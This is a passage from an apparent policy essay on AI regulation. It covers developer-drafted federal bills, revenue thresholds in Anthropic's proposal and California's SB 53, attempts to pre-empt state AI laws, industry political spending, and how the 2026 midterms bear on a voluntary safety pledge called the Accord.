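If competitors can't enforce a pledge among themselves, a company that wants everyone to take precautions has to ask for a law, and several have. Lawfare notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a federal AI governance framework in June 2026, and that Google's framework used the FINRA structure. In October, Politico reported on a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted.

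In an earlier version of its position, set out in July 2025, Anthropic proposed that large developers should have to publish a safety framework and a report on each model, and that lying about compliance should be illegal. It suggested the rules could apply to companies with around $100 million in yearly revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research and capital spending. California later set the revenue threshold for most of the duties in SB 53 at $500 million, which exempts more companies.

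A proposal's threshold helps show whom it would burden. A company trying to hold back small competitors would prefer a low threshold. Anthropic's lower revenue figure is consistent with that motive, but publishing two kinds of document costs so little that it would hardly keep anyone out. The spending test also makes good sense for safety, because a well-funded start-up can build a dangerous model before it sells anything.

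### Replacing state laws

Many AI companies want a single national rule instead of fifty state ones. That is reasonable, but the result depends on what the national rule requires. If Congress cancelled the state laws and left only the Accord, a pledge would have replaced binding law.

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without replacing them. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

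In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money and asked officials to draft a national law that would override conflicting state rules. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 took effect the following month.

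The wording of any override would also affect accident victims. State courts decide most negligence claims, and a broad ban on state AI rules might block some of those claims unless Congress expressly preserved them.

Companies and investors who want lighter rules also have more direct methods than a pledge. Leading the Future, a political group whose early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Brockman, who had helped fund Leading the Future's campaign against strict state laws, later signed the Accord, a voluntary safety pledge, for OpenAI. The two actions are compatible, but the pre-emption theory would predict this combination.

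### The Congress of 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that strong legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass without it. Congress now looks less likely to override state laws without passing strong federal rules in exchange.

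Stricter rules have some support in both parties. In 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme and fine them at least $1 million a day for deploying one without complying. By comparison, SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

The election gave the companies that signed the Accord more to gain from a pledge that might prevent a law, and more to lose if they were seen to break one. If the auditors are in place and doing useful work by spring, opponents of a new law will be able to argue that the voluntary system deserves more time. But missing their own deadlines would strengthen the case for legislation.

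Congress can also obtain information that the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. A committee could demand the auditors' contracts and reports without the president's signature.
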